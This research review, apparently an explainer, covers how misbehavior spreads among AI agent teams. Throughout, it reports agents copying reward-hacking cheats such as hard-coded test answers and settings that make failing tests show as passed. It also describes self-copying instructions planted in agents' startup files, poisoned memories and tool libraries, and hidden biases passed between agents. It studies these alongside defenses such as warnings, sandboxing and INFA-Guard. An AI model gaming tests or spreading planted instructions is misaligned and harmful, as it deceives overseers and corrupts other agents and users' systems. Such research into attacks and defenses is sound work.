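Vaid also used a probe, a simple measurement of a model's internal activity, on one small open model, Llama-3.1-8B. The probe gave 0 for an agent working alone and 1 for an agent with explicit permission to cheat. Agents that saw an accepted cheat scored 0.49, and agents that saw the same cheat without labels scored 0.35. The margins of error overlap, so the probe adds little evidence that the label itself has an effect.

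Most agents copied a cheat even when the record marked it as rejected, so permission alone can't explain the copying. Lone agents also cheated more often after seeing an anonymous working example with no sign of approval, in 12 of 60 cases compared with 4 of 60 without it. Telling them that the example came from an accepted teammate made no further difference. However, these agents could read the faulty test themselves, and returning the number needed to pass it is not a hard trick to invent.

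Some agents may also have taken the acceptance as evidence that the test was right and the task description was wrong. A note saying that the test was faulty reduced copying from 86% to 44% in gpt-4.1 and from 61% to 32% in gpt-5.6-terra, but only from 95% to 81% in gpt-5.6-luna. The problem with an agent that holds this belief is more a mistake about the job than a willingness to cheat, and correcting the test would fix it.

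The right repair depends on which explanation is correct. If other agents take the cheat as permission, the overseer should correct the label and announce the correction. If they copy it as a method, the overseer must remove the code. Doing both seems sensible, although Vaid did not test whether deleting a rejected cheat from the record stops the copying.

### Models that copy and models that refuse

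Seeing an accepted cheat made every OpenAI model that Vaid tested, and two small open models, cheat more. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated. It reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat, so it had understood the problem and chosen not to exploit it. This fits the separate tests in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026), which gave models working alone a chance to score well by unintended means. Claude models did so least and Grok 4 most.

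In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) found nearly the opposite order. They showed clean coding agents three to ten solutions that a cheating teammate had written for other problems. In one set-up, the teammate cheated with a settings file that makes failing tests show up as passed. Claude Opus 4.7 copied this cheat in 52% to 85% of its submissions and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 69% to 77%, while GPT-5.5 did so in less than 1%.

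Several differences between the studies could explain the conflict. They tested different models, and Claude Opus 5, a later model than Opus 4.7, copied in only 15% to 17% of submissions. The cheats also differed, and a programmer might reuse a settings file because it looks like part of an ordinary test setup. Perhaps most important, Hu and colleagues gave the copying agents no rule against cheating, while Vaid stated one in every condition. An agent that closely follows explicit rules could therefore do well in Vaid's study and badly in Hu's.

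GPT-5.5 still cheated sometimes, despite its low score. When its first attempt failed and it received the error report, it used the settings-file cheat in 15% of cases after seeing three of the teammate's solutions and in 25% after seeing ten. Overseers who compare models only on first attempts would miss this. They also can't assume that models will rank the same way in their own set-up as in another.

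### A convert that spreads the cheat better than its source

Hu and colleagues also tested what happens when the source leaves. They arranged six coding agents in a chain, where each agent saw only the passing solutions of the one before it. The source took part only in the first step. On the full set of problems, honest solutions gradually replaced the cheats. On problems the model usually failed, cheating persisted in several chains, and in some it grew.

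Their analysis explains why difficulty matters. Suppose a small share *x* of the passing solutions are cheats, and the next agent looks at *k* of them. The chance that one of the *k* is a cheat is about *kx*. If an agent that sees one cheat copies it with probability θ, the next agent produces a cheat with probability about *kθx*. It produces an honest passing solution with probability *u*, so the new share of cheats is about *kθx*/*u*. The share therefore grows at each step if *kθ*/*u* is greater than 1 and shrinks if it is less than 1.

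Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent sees five solutions and, when one of them is a cheat, copies it 10% of the time. On easy problems that the agent solves 80% of the time, the factor is 5 × 0.1 / 0.8, or about 0.6, and cheating dies out. On hard problems that it solves 25% of the time, the factor is 2, and cheating spreads. The agent is equally willing to copy in both cases, but hard problems produce less honest work. Giving a team problems within its ability can therefore contain cheating without having to identify which agents started it and which copied it.

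In one chain, the original source was Gemma-3-12B, a small model whose cheat simply ended the test program before it could check anything. The six agents after it ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro. They began to place the early exit inside normal-looking code, with comments that justified it, and the justifications became more frequent and more persuasive along the chain. The researchers then showed clean agents either the source's solutions or those of the sixth agent. With ten solutions in view, the cheat spread as follows:

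| Model of the clean agent | Copied from the original source | Copied from the sixth agent |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 16% | 87% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 15% | 83% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 19% | 60% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 19% | 44% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 12% | 24% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 1% |

The sixth agent had itself been corrupted, and it was far more effective at spreading the cheating than the source had been. Part of the difference may come from its stronger model, which writes more convincing code for any purpose. The cause hardly matters to an overseer. A plan to treat the source strictly and correct the corrupted agents lightly would have focused on the agent that spread the cheating less.

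Hu and colleagues found that review gave some protection when a cheating planner advised clean coders. They tried two kinds of review separately. Asking the coders to check their own work reduced cheating for every model tested. Having a separate agent accept or reject the code blocked most cheats, but these reviewers also rejected some genuine solutions. Most reviewers let more cheats through when they could see that the code had passed the automatic tests, so a false pass can mislead the reviewer as well as the team.

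### Where the first cheat came from in these studies

The main limit of this evidence is that the researchers supplied most of the source agents. Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments. When cheating arose without being planted, much of it followed from one sentence in the teams' instructions. Hu and colleagues trained their source agents in two steps, first on invented documents describing ways to fool the tests and then with rewards for passing the tests. Source agents that went through only one step spread almost no cheating. According to Vaid, a study by Muralimohan and colleagues (2026) also began by inducing one agent to cheat.

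These experiments can therefore show how readily other agents follow a cheat, but not how often a first cheat appears in deployed teams. All of Vaid's tasks were short programming problems with one faulty test, and most of the experiments used a single inexpensive model. Sound tests would give agents less reason to cheat and would not reject honest code.

In most of Vaid's experiments, the first cheater was an entry planted in a file, so nobody could warn, reset or retrain it. The study compares several treatments for agents exposed to a cheat, but none for a live agent that started one.

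## Instructions that copy themselves, and biases that pass unnoticed

Replacing Vaid's coding agents with fresh ones removed most of the cheating they had picked up, because seeing the cheat had changed only their context. A restart does much less for an agent that has saved a bad instruction in a file it reads whenever it starts. If the instruction includes a command to pass it on, the corrupted agent can do everything the source did, and there is less reason to treat the two differently. A bias can also spread covertly in messages that look harmless, so an overseer may not notice the source or the agents it corrupts.

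### How an instruction gets into an agent's files

Many personal agents run for weeks on their owner's computer and keep their standing instructions in text files. OpenClaw, an open-source program for running such agents, loads these files at the start of every session without checking who wrote the text, and the agent can edit the files itself. In *AgentWorm*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) built an attack on this setup and tested it on an isolated private network.

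The attack spreads when an affected agent recommends some setup steps to another agent in a shared chat. The second agent takes this for a routine request and copies the steps into its startup file. The next time that agent starts, OpenClaw loads the file and the agent carries out the harmful action among the steps. The steps also include recommending them to other agents, so it soon passes them to a third. The researchers tried three ways to deliver the instruction: a web page, an add-on from a public marketplace, and the chat message itself.

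The attack succeeded in 63% of 2,250 trials. A trial counted as a success only if the victim saved the instruction, acted on it after a restart and passed it on. The rate ranged from 40% for the model Kimi-K2.5 to 84% for Minimax-M2.5. Attacks through add-ons succeeded most often, at 82%. Repeated attempts also raised the success rate, which for DeepSeek-V3.2 was 54% on the first attempt and 78% within three. None of the five models came from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, so the rates may not apply to those companies' agents.

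In another 90 trials, the researchers restarted each victim five times. The instruction was still in the file after the fifth restart in all 90. On average, the agents acted on it again after 78% to 90% of restarts, depending on the route, so restarting an agent corrupted this way usually sets off the harmful action.

### A convert that works as a new source

After the restart, the corrupted agent's context no longer contains the message that misled it, and the bad instruction appears among the agent's own standing instructions. An overseer who reads only the latest transcript will find no other agent to blame and may well record the corrupted agent as a source of the misbehavior.

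Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Mind Viruses*, measured how well such converts spread instructions. They planted one in an agent's startup file and paired that agent with clean ones for short conversations. They then wiped the agents' contexts but kept their files, paired the new converts with more clean agents, and repeated this over several steps. The instructions, which a language model had written and improved by trial and error, ranged from leaving an advertisement in a text file to deleting a user's files.

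| Agent spreading the instruction | Partner took it up | Agent failed to pass it on | Partner did not take it up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original source | 61% | 1% | 38% |
| Convert with the instruction in its startup file | 55% | 23% | 22% |
| Convert with the instruction in another file | 17% | 68% | 14% |

Of the converts, 88% had the instruction in their startup file, and these were almost as infectious as the source. The rest often overlooked the instruction when they started up. An agent's infectiousness therefore depended far more on where it kept the instruction than on whether it was the source or a convert.

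The difference is large enough to determine whether an outbreak grows. At these rates, the reproduction number *R* passes 1 once each convert meets about two other agents if the instruction is in its startup file, or about six if it is elsewhere. An overseer short of time would do better to check every agent's startup file than to search for the agent that began the outbreak.

The content can change as it spreads. The researchers also planted beliefs, such as support for AI rights or for one country's dominance, and followed them for up to ten steps. Some survived intact, but others changed and still spread just as well. One message about AI rights lost its position on rights and became a custom of treating other agents as real minds. A message about American dominance became a note about the agents' dependence on a common type of computer system. A search for the source's original words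 would miss agents that adopted these later versions, and it would be hard to predict what those agents might do from the source's aims.

Removing the source may also fail to stop the spread once the agents it corrupted have made their own copies. In *EVOMAL*, Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026) planted harmful examples in the shared tool libraries that coding agents imitate when they write new tools. The agents reproduced the harmful code in new tools on 20% to 42% of tasks, depending on the model, and the libraries ended up with five to nine times as many harmful tools as the researchers had planted. When the researchers removed the planted tools, three of the six models stayed infected. Qwen3 was still adding harmful tools on 68% of tasks in the fifth round, because it was now copying harmful tools that agents had written.

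*Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey, cautions that this result holds for one five-round procedure and does not show that such code would sustain itself everywhere. Evidence from Moltbook, a real social network for AI agents, supports this caution. Papadopoulos and colleagues searched its posts and found about 2,000 that tried to spread something like a self-copying instruction. In the most prominent case, seven accounts with closely matched schedules wrote the great majority of the posts. Some other agents did as the posts asked, but the researchers found no sign that those agents recruited anyone else. When the seven accounts stopped posting, the activity soon died down. Removing those accounts would have been enough there, because the agents they influenced were not spreading the instruction further.

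### Cleaning up after a self-copying instruction

Once corrupted agents can corrupt others, an overseer who cleans them one at a time may fail to keep up, since those still corrupted can convert the cleaned agents again. Zhang and colleagues estimated the effect with a model similar to Gu and colleagues' equation for paired chats. They assumed that each affected agent contacts five others per round and converts them as often as in their trials. Even if overseers cleaned half of the affected agents every round, they estimated that 37% to 58% of the population would remain affected, depending on which AI model the agents ran on.

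Their formula also gives how much cleaning would end the outbreak. If each affected agent contacts *k* others per round and affects a share *q* of them, overseers have to clean more than *kq*/(1 + *kq*) of the affected agents every round. With five contacts, the threshold is 67% for Kimi-K2.5 and 81% for Minimax-M2.5. These figures are probably too high. Zhang and colleagues expect slower spread in practice, because real chats contain other messages and people who may notice something odd. But Papadopoulos and colleagues similarly conclude, without a formula, that when much of a network is affected, overseers have to reset most of the affected agents at once or make them immune.

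An agent that is blocked from carrying out a harmful instruction can still spread it. When Zhang and colleagues blocked the commands the attack needed, no agent carried out the harmful action, but 75% of victims still saved the instruction and 70% passed it on, compared with 79% and 76% without the block. An overseer who looked only for harmful actions would have found no corrupted agents, while the instruction kept reaching new agents, including any without the block.

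Running the agent's tools in a sandbox, a sealed environment that the system discards after each session, stopped the attack completely because the agent's edits never reached the real startup file. Presumably, the agent can't keep useful edits to that file either. None of the 82 public OpenClaw settings files that the researchers could read had the sandbox turned on. Hermes Agent, a similar program, has a less drastic design that also helped somewhat. It loads the full text of an add-on only when the agent asks for it, and an adapted version of the attack succeeded there in 57% of 60 trials. The comparable rate on OpenClaw was 91%.

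Agents that are already affected need their files repaired, because deleting everything would also destroy useful notes. In *MemSecBench* (2026), a test of memory poisoning and repair, cleaning removed the harmful entry in 86% of successfully poisoned cases but preserved the good memories in only 63%. It did both in 56%.

*memorywire* (2026), which proposes a common format for agents' memory operations, found that a record of where each memory entry came from helped recovery most. Software that searched for suspicious content scored only 0.036 on a scale from 0 to 1, where doing nothing scores 0, because the planted entries were plausible falsehoods. Tracing is therefore useful even when the agent that started the misbehavior and the agents it corrupted need the same repair. But the overseer has to trace the individual entries in each agent's files, and can do much of that without knowing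 which agent was first.

### Warnings, vaccines and their cost

To protect the clean agents in their own set-up, Papadopoulos and colleagues added a short paragraph to each one's startup file. It warned that some agents carried self-spreading ideas and told the agent to refuse any request it was also asked to pass on. None of the harmful or annoying actions spread among the warned agents. The researchers then tried more than 150 new instructions designed to defeat the warning in Claude Haiku 4.5, and none got past the first agent.

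In many conversations the warned agent also persuaded its partner to delete the bad instruction. One protected agent could therefore repair another without knowing whether that agent had started the misbehavior or been corrupted. Even without the warning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 removed the instruction when it was planted in its own startup file, and alerted its partner. But as in Rodríguez Salgado's scenarios, more capable models weren't always more resistant. GPT-5.4 was about as easy to affect as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

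Warnings did much less against the attack on OpenClaw. General advice to be careful lowered its success rate from 65% to 55%, and the strictest warning, which forbade agents to change their own files at another agent's request, lowered it to 37%. Zhang and colleagues report that agents often found the warning and the bad instruction in the same file and followed whichever gave more concrete steps. The wording may matter too, though neither team tested the other's warning. The warning in *Mind Viruses* targeted the request to copy the instruction and pass it on, and an openly self-copying instruction can hardly spread without that request.

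A warned agent might also become suspicious of ordinary colleagues. The main experiments in *Mind Viruses* did not test for this, but Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues (2025) did in *Multi-Agent Security Tax*, though with models from 2024 and earlier. They simulated a chemistry laboratory run by seven agents and sent one of them an instruction that would lead the team to cause an explosion. They compared two protections, a written instruction to watch for attacks and a "vaccine", which was a false memory of having safely handled a harmful request. Each had a passive version, in which the agent only refused, and an active version, in which it also warned the others.

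In a separate test, the researchers gave agents unusual but harmless requests to see whether the protection made them less cooperative. The results, averaged over five models, were:

| Protection | Runs without an explosion | Harmless requests accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | 87.1% |
| Passive instruction | 87.2% | 52.3% |
| Active instruction | 87.8% | 60.7% |
| Passive vaccine | 83.3% | 87.5% |
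| Active vaccine | 90.0% | 87.6% |

The instructions worked about as well as the vaccines but made agents refuse far more harmless requests. One version of GPT-4o accepted 92% of these requests without protection and 17% with the active instruction. The vaccines didn't have this effect on average, perhaps because they show an agent an example of an attack, while a general instruction leaves it to guess what one looks like. But the vaccines weren't reliable for every model. GPT-4o mini avoided the explosion in half of its runs with or without the passive vaccine. Peigné and colleagues also acknowledge that accepting an odd request is only a rough measure of teamwork.

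A written instruction doesn't have to make agents less useful. Wu, Shi and colleagues added one that discouraged agents from copying the structure of the harmful tools. Agents then wrote harmful tools on at most 6.7% of tasks, with no statistically significant drop in the number of tasks they completed. That instruction addressed one habit, whereas Peigné and colleagues told agents to be wary of attacks in general.

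The overseer can give all of these protections to every agent before anything goes wrong, without having to predict which one will start the misbehavior. This is a reason to treat agents alike in prevention, whether or not they should be treated alike in repair.

### A bias that no message mentions

An agent can refuse to pass on a self-copying instruction only if it can recognize one. Some biases give it nothing to recognize. For example, telling a language model to love a particular three-digit number can make it more likely to name a particular animal as its favorite, although the two have no obvious connection. In *Thought Virus*, Weckbecker, Müller and colleagues (2026) tested whether this bias could pass from agent to agent.

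The researchers told the first of six agents to love a particular number and spread its enthusiasm. In one layout, messages went down a chain from the first agent to the sixth. In the other, replies also came back up. The researchers discarded the conversations that mentioned the animal, less than 1% of the total, and then asked every agent for its favorite animal. They also ran the same conversations with random numbers, to separate the effect of the chosen numbers from the effect of talking about numbers at all.

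The bias weakened along the chain but didn't always disappear. With the most effective number for lions, the first agent named the lion about 66 times as often as it did after a conversation about random numbers. The sixth agent named it about 6 times as often. For the first three agents, the effect was statistically significant in all but one combination of agent and animal. By the sixth agent, it was significant for only three of the ten animals. The two layouts gave similar results. These figures come from Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024.

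The later agents changed their answers after receiving only another agent's remarks about a number, which contained no bad requests or false statements. A filter for hostile messages would find nothing, and reading the transcript would not reveal why the answers had changed.

A preference for an animal is harmless, so the researchers also tested truthfulness. Three agents in a chain talked about a number and then answered 684 multiple-choice questions based on common misconceptions. In advance tests, some of the numbers had lowered the first agent's accuracy and others had raised it. The third agent, which had received no hostile instructions, averaged 73.8% after conversations about the numbers that lowered accuracy and 74.2% after conversations about those that raised it. The gap between the worst number and the best was 1.3 percentage points.

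The hidden bias reached the third agent, but its effect was tiny. The same model scored 78.7% under a neutral instruction, and the agent scored more than four points lower whichever kind of number the conversation was about. Most of the loss seems to come from seeing an odd conversation, so an overseer who attributed the drop to a covert attack would be mostly wrong.

### Can fading strength lead back to the source?

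If a bias weakens with every step, the most biased agent might be the source. The full results for ten animals allow a rough check of this. The table covers four of those animals. For each agent, it gives the rate at which the agent named the animal after a conversation about the most effective number, divided by the rate after a conversation about random numbers.

| Animal | 1st agent | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | 6th |
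|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lion | 65.6 | 24.7 | 23.9 | 7.5 | 5.5 | 6.3 |
| Penguin | 6.8 | 3.5 | 2.6 | 2.4 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| Kangaroo | 9.2 | 8.6 | 5.2 | 3.9 | 5.4 | 7.2 |
| Giraffe | 2.7 | 2.3 | 2.5 | 2.8 | 2.3 | 3.7 |

The first agent had the strongest bias for eight of the ten animals, including lions, so the strength of a bias can suggest where it began. But picking the most biased agent would have been wrong for giraffes, where the sixth agent's bias was strongest. Strength is also a poor guide to the path a bias took, since the bias fell at every step for only two animals, penguins and orangutans.

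An overseer would also have a harder job than the researchers, who knew which animal to ask about and based each figure on 20 conversations per number and 200 answers from each agent. The bias may also be harder to trace in a team that uses several models. Weckbecker and colleagues note that a number linked to lions in one model may have no such link in another. An agent running on the second model could pass on the enthusiasm for the number without showing any bias itself.

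Strength is even less useful for tracing self-copying instructions. In *Mind Viruses*, the share of partners that took up an action instruction dropped a little at the second step and then stayed roughly level, because agents usually copied the text word for word, so the last agent to take it up looked much like the first. But when the instruction against OpenClaw spread as an ordinary chat message, each agent reworded it, and a coordinator's order became a colleague's suggestion. An overseer might be able to work out the sequence of such copies from how vague they have become, though Zhang and colleagues did not try this.

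### Drift without a source

Agents sometimes change one another without any one of them starting it. In *Mitigating Misalignment Contagion by Steering with Implicit Traits*, Chang, Luss and colleagues (2026) had three agents play games in which each could cooperate with the others or exploit them. Before and after the games, the agents answered yes-or-no questions about their values. In some games, all three were told to play competitively. In others, one was told to win by any means, including lying, and another was told to value cooperation.

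The table shows the change, in percentage points, in an ordinary player's score for Machiavellianism, a willingness to manipulate others. An ordinary player has only the competitive instruction. The last two columns cover games with a malicious player in which the researchers tried to prevent the change.

| Model | Three ordinary players | One malicious player | Repeating the instructions | Adding trait statements |
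|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | +14 | +25 | +38 | −2 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | +6 | +36 | +45 | +4 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | −9 | −8 | +7 | −19 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0 | +1 | +2 | +1 |

DeepSeek became more manipulative even when all three players started out the same. No agent in those games fits the definition of a source, and the most likely cause is the competition itself. A malicious player made things worse, to a degree that depended on the model. On these figures, removing the malicious player would undo most of Llama's change and less than half of DeepSeek's. The other two models hardly changed or became less manipulative, so not all models drift this way.

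Repeating the original instructions before every turn made the problem worse. Chang and colleagues think this is because the instructions left out traits that the model normally shows without being told to, such as kindness. The instructions also opened by calling the agent a competitive player, so repeating them may have encouraged competition.

Their alternative is to write the missing traits down. Before the games, they identified the traits for which an agent gave matching answers to more than 85% of the questions. During the games, they repeated the instructions with a statement expressing one or more of those traits, such as one about treating people with kindness. This did better than repeating the instructions alone in 33 of 40 comparisons. However, the statements came from the same collection as the test questions, so the agents may partly have been repeating what they had just read.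 The scores also measure questionnaire answers, which may differ from how an agent acts.

Trait statements treat the agent that has drifted and don't require anyone to find the source of the drift, which is useful when there isn't one. They require a profile of the agent from before it drifted. An overseer who never made one could probably get it by asking a fresh copy of the model, with the same instructions, the same questions.

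## INFA-Guard: replacing attackers and correcting the agents they misled

Unlike warnings and trait statements, INFA-Guard, a defense that Zhou and colleagues published in January 2026, depends on identifying which agent started the misbehavior. After each round of messages, a detector sorts the agents into attackers, infected agents and clean agents. The defense then replaces the attackers and corrects the infected agents' replies. The researchers planted the attackers, and most of the infected agents were clean until other agents misled them.

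### Which agents count as infected

In the tests, a team of agents answers a question over several rounds. Each agent answers alone in round 0, then reads other agents' replies and answers again. An agent that the attacker does not control counts as infected once its correct first answer changes to a wrong one. In attacks through tools, a wrong answer is one that follows the planted instruction.

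This would also catch an agent that answers correctly and then changes its mind because another honest agent made a mistaken argument. Correcting its reply would be reasonable, but a search for an attacker would find nobody, or the wrong agent.

An agent that was wrong in round 0 can never count as infected, even if an attacker's arguments keep it wrong. Agents often start out wrong. In the tests of *G-Safeguard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), an earlier defense whose test set-up INFA-Guard adopts, about 29% of GPT-4o-mini's answers to commonsense questions were wrong before the agents had exchanged any messages. Both papers define the attack success rate as the share of agents that behave maliciously or incorrectly, so a defense can improve its score by fixing errors that no attacker caused.

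### What remains when only the attackers are handled

To show that infected agents matter, Zhou and colleagues let attackers start the spread in one round, then compared no defense, a defense against attackers only, and a defense against both attackers and infected agents. By round 3, attack success was higher with the attacker-only defense than with the defense against both, by 11 percentage points for memory attacks and 30 points for tool attacks.

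Those figures compare two defenses at the same moment, so they don't measure growth over time, which was smaller. When the defense handled only the attackers, attack success rose between rounds 1 and 3 by 7 points for memory attacks and 5 points for tool attacks.

The paper concludes that infected agents spread the harm, but the 30-point gap is weak evidence of that. The attack success rate includes the infected agents' own bad replies, so correcting those replies would lower it even if infected agents never influenced anyone. The rate also rose by only 5 points after round 1, so most of the agents affected by tool attacks had probably gone wrong by then. The later rises are better evidence of spread, although some agents may have been slow to act on what the attackers had told them. Either way, dealing with the attackers alone left many agents giving bad answers.

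### How the detector sorts the agents

A small language model turns each reply into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. For each agent, the detector uses the embedding of the latest reply, the change since the previous round, and the average over all rounds so far. The change is useful because an infected agent, by definition, has switched from a right answer to a wrong one. In round 1 there is no earlier reply, so the detector can't use the change.

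A graph neural network then combines each agent's numbers with the messages it receives and the numbers of the agents that sent them. Each layer of the network adds information from one step further away in the communication graph. The detector has separate branches for early and late rounds. The late branch has more layers because harm may have traveled further by then.

The network estimates the probability that each agent is an attacker and the probability that it is infected. Zhou and colleagues trained the network on simulated attacks in which they knew each agent's true group.

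They also built in a neighbor rule: an infected agent must have at least one neighbor that is an attacker or is itself infected. During training, the detector pays a penalty for breaking this rule. If *p* is an agent's probability of being infected, *a* the highest attacker probability among its neighbors and *b* the highest infected probability among them, the penalty is based on

*p* × (1 − *a*)² × (1 − *b*)².

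With *p* at 0.9, *a* at 0.1 and *b* at 0.2, this value is about 0.47. If one neighbor looks like an attacker, so that *a* is 0.9, the value drops to about 0.006. The detector therefore learns to avoid labeling an agent infected when all its neighbors look clean.

The method applies the rule again after the detector makes its predictions. If an agent labeled infected has no suspect neighbor, the method dismisses the label as a false alarm when the agent is more than two links from any known attacker and its probability of being infected is steady. Otherwise, it labels the most suspicious neighbor as an attacker or as infected, on the assumption that the detector missed it. It also labels a neighbor when an agent labeled clean shows a sharp rise in its probability of being infected.

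Zhou and colleagues' proof of the neighbor rule assumes its conclusion. It treats an infected agent with only clean neighbors as a contradiction, but that is a contradiction only if every infection arrives in a neighbor's message. The rule is therefore an assumption about how infection spreads, and it fails if agents influence each other through a shared file or a network path missing from the communication graph.

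### How the two treatments work

INFA-Guard replaces an attacker with a copy of the agent that seems least likely to be an attacker. The copy has that agent's model, role, memory and tools, and takes over the attacker's links to the rest of the team. If no agent looks clean, INFA-Guard doesn't replace the attacker.

An infected agent keeps its place, memory and role. GPT-4o rewrites the agent's latest reply to remove misleading or unsafe content, so the other agents read the corrected version. The infected agent is supposed to recover over the following rounds, as good messages outnumber bad ones.

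Attackers and infected agents need different treatment in these tests because they respond differently to correction. An attacker still has the hostile instruction or false documents in its context, so it will produce another bad reply in the next round even after a correction. An infected agent has only been persuaded, so it may change its answer when given better arguments.

The attackers ran on the same model as the other agents, and nothing was wrong with their weights. In the memory attacks, the "attacker" was a helpful assistant that had been given false documents and told to answer from them and convince the others. Removing the documents would probably have worked as well as replacing the agent. The tests don't cover attackers with flawed weights, which INFA-Guard might not fix anyway if the agent it copies as a replacement runs on the same model.

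Replacement also suits these teams unusually well because every agent has the same job. In the team with a tester, a reviewer and a releaser, replacing the tester with a copy of the reviewer would leave nobody to run the tests.

Correction is also limited because it changes only the agent's reply. If the agent has saved a bad instruction in its startup file, the instruction will still be there after GPT-4o cleans up the message. *MAPLE-Guard* (2026), a defense against poisoned memory, used for comparison an adapted version of INFA-Guard that relied on the communication graph and had no record of where memory entries came from.

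### Results against no defense and against G-Safeguard

G-Safeguard also runs a graph neural network over the team's messages, but it gives each agent only one score, the probability that it is under attack. It then cuts the outgoing links of every agent with a high score. These agents can still read messages from the other agents but can no longer influence them.

The two papers disagree about which agents G-Safeguard is meant to catch. Zhou and colleagues say it looks only for the original attackers and overlooks infected agents. Wang and colleagues describe a set of attacked agents that grows as the harm spreads, and they say their method also finds agents corrupted along the way. By their account, G-Safeguard treats these agents the same way as the original attackers.

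The table shows the attack success rate after three rounds in teams with randomly arranged links. The first three rows cover prompt injections on different kinds of questions.

| Attack | GPT-4o-mini, no defense | G-Safeguard | INFA-Guard | Qwen3-235B, no defense | G-Safeguard | INFA-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commonsense questions | 59.3% | 31.7% | 23.3% | 79.3% | 26.3% | 13.4% |
| Exam questions | 41.0% | 17.5% | 15.0% | 58.3% | 22.7% | 20.0% |
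| School mathematics | 18.0% | 6.7% | 6.7% | 11.0% | 3.3% | 3.3% |
| Tool attack | 67.5% | 13.1% | 2.1% | 14.3% | 7.3% | 3.7% |
| Memory attack | 38.3% | 18.0% | 6.1% | 44.0% | 13.3% | 8.7% |

Zhou and colleagues report average improvements of 33% and 4.5%. The 33% is the average drop, in percentage points, compared with no defense across the ten pairs of results in the table. The 4.5% is the average lead over the best rival defense in each of those ten tests, which was usually G-Safeguard. In one test, AgentSafe, which restricts what agents can access, beat INFA-Guard by holding tool attacks on Qwen3-235B to 0.3%.

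INFA-Guard leads G-Safeguard by an average of 5.8 points. G-Safeguard, which puts all suspect agents in a single category, therefore achieved about 27 of the 33 points. Any protection added by distinguishing attackers from infected agents is the smaller part of the total.

INFA-Guard's lead is also uneven. It is 11 to 12 points for tool and memory attacks on GPT-4o-mini, but zero for school mathematics, where the errors left under both defenses are probably ones the model makes even without an attack. Most of the team-level scores are multiples of one sixtieth, which suggests about 60 questions per test. If so, for memory attacks on GPT-4o-mini, the majority of the team was right on 58 questions with INFA-Guard and 50 with G-Safeguard. For exam questions, the counts were 51 and 49, a difference too small to mean much.

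INFA-Guard also worked in larger teams without further training. Compared with teams without it, it reduced attack success after three rounds from 20.9% to 9.1% with 20 agents and from 17.3% to 9.2% with 50. In the team of 50, the rate also fell from round to round, which Zhou and colleagues call self-healing, but by only one percentage point in total.

These larger tests didn't include another defense for comparison, so they don't show that the distinction matters more as teams grow. In their own tests, Wang and colleagues reduced attack success from 25.9% to zero with 20 agents and from 23.0% to 3.5% with 50. Their agents made no mistakes before the attack, so the two sets of results aren't directly comparable.

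### Does different treatment explain the improvement?

INFA-Guard differs from G-Safeguard in both detection and treatment. Zhou and colleagues ran an ablation, removing one component at a time. Removing the two treatments raised attack success the most, from 6.1% to 12.9%. That version seems to have cut the links of all suspect agents instead, as G-Safeguard does.

The 6.1% matches the result for memory attacks on GPT-4o-mini, where G-Safeguard scored 18.0%. If the ablation used the same test, better detection, with links still cut, accounts for about 5 points of the improvement, and replacing and correcting agents instead of cutting them off accounts for about 7.

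So the treatments matter, but the ablation can't show that treating attackers and infected agents differently matters. Testing this would require one version that replaces every suspect agent and another that corrects every suspect agent, and the paper has neither. Either might do just as well on these tests. The team loses little by replacing an infected agent when every agent has the same job, and correcting an attacker's reply every round would keep its bad arguments from the team as long as the detector kept catching it.

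Some of the improvement could also come from using a stronger model to correct ordinary mistakes. GPT-4o, which does the correcting, is stronger than GPT-4o-mini and is instructed to give the correct answer as well as remove bad content. INFA-Guard's 23.3% on commonsense questions is lower than the 29% that GPT-4o-mini got wrong in Wang and colleagues' tests before any attacker had spoken, though the questions may have differed.

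A stronger model is not enough by itself, though. Zhou and colleagues also tested Inspector, an older defense in which a reviewing agent checks and corrects messages from the whole team. Inspector also used GPT-4o, but attack success was still 25.5% for memory attacks on GPT-4o-mini and 76.3% for commonsense questions on Qwen3-235B. Inspector comes closest to treating every agent alike, but it has its own instructions and no detector, so its poor results don't show that equal treatment fails.

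The comparison with Inspector does show one practical advantage of sorting agents. Inspector's reviewer read more than twice as much text as the agents did, whereas INFA-Guard's corrector read about 7% as much. An overseer who can narrow down the suspects makes far fewer corrections, whether or not the attackers then need different treatment. Yan and colleagues later compared INFA-Guard directly with their own method, which repairs sources and reruns the steps that followed.

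### What a wrong label costs

Because INFA-Guard treats attackers differently from the agents they misled, a detection error can result in an agent getting the wrong treatment. The consequences depend on the type of error.

| True state | Labeled clean | Labeled infected | Labeled attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | No harm | GPT-4o rewrites a sound reply and may remove a useful objection | The team loses the agent's memory, role and independent view |
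| Infected | It keeps giving bad answers and may mislead others | Correct treatment | The team loses its good work along with the bad |
| Attacker | It keeps misleading others | One reply improves, but the cause remains | Correct treatment |

If the defense mistakes an attacker for an infected agent, the attacker stays in the system and the defense has to catch it again every round. If the detector catches the attacker 90% of the time, independently in each round, the chance that at least one bad reply gets through is 1 − 0.9³, or 27%, over three rounds, and 88% over twenty. The tests lasted three rounds, so they understate the harm this mistake would do in a long project.

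INFA-Guard replaces an attacker with a copy of the apparently clean agent that has the lowest estimated probability of being an attacker, including that agent's memory. If the copied agent was misled but not detected, the team ends up with two agents that hold the same false belief.

Whether to replace or correct a suspect agent depends on how much harm each mistake would do. Let *S* be the harm from only correcting an attacker that should have been replaced, and *C* the harm from replacing an infected agent that needed only a correction. If the probability that the suspect is an attacker is *q*, replacement is better when *q* exceeds *C*/(*C* + *S*). If *S* is four times as large as *C*, the overseer should replace any suspect with more than a 20% chance of being an attacker. If the agent is halfway through work that nobody else can finish, *C* might be four times as large as *S*, which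 raises the threshold to 80%.

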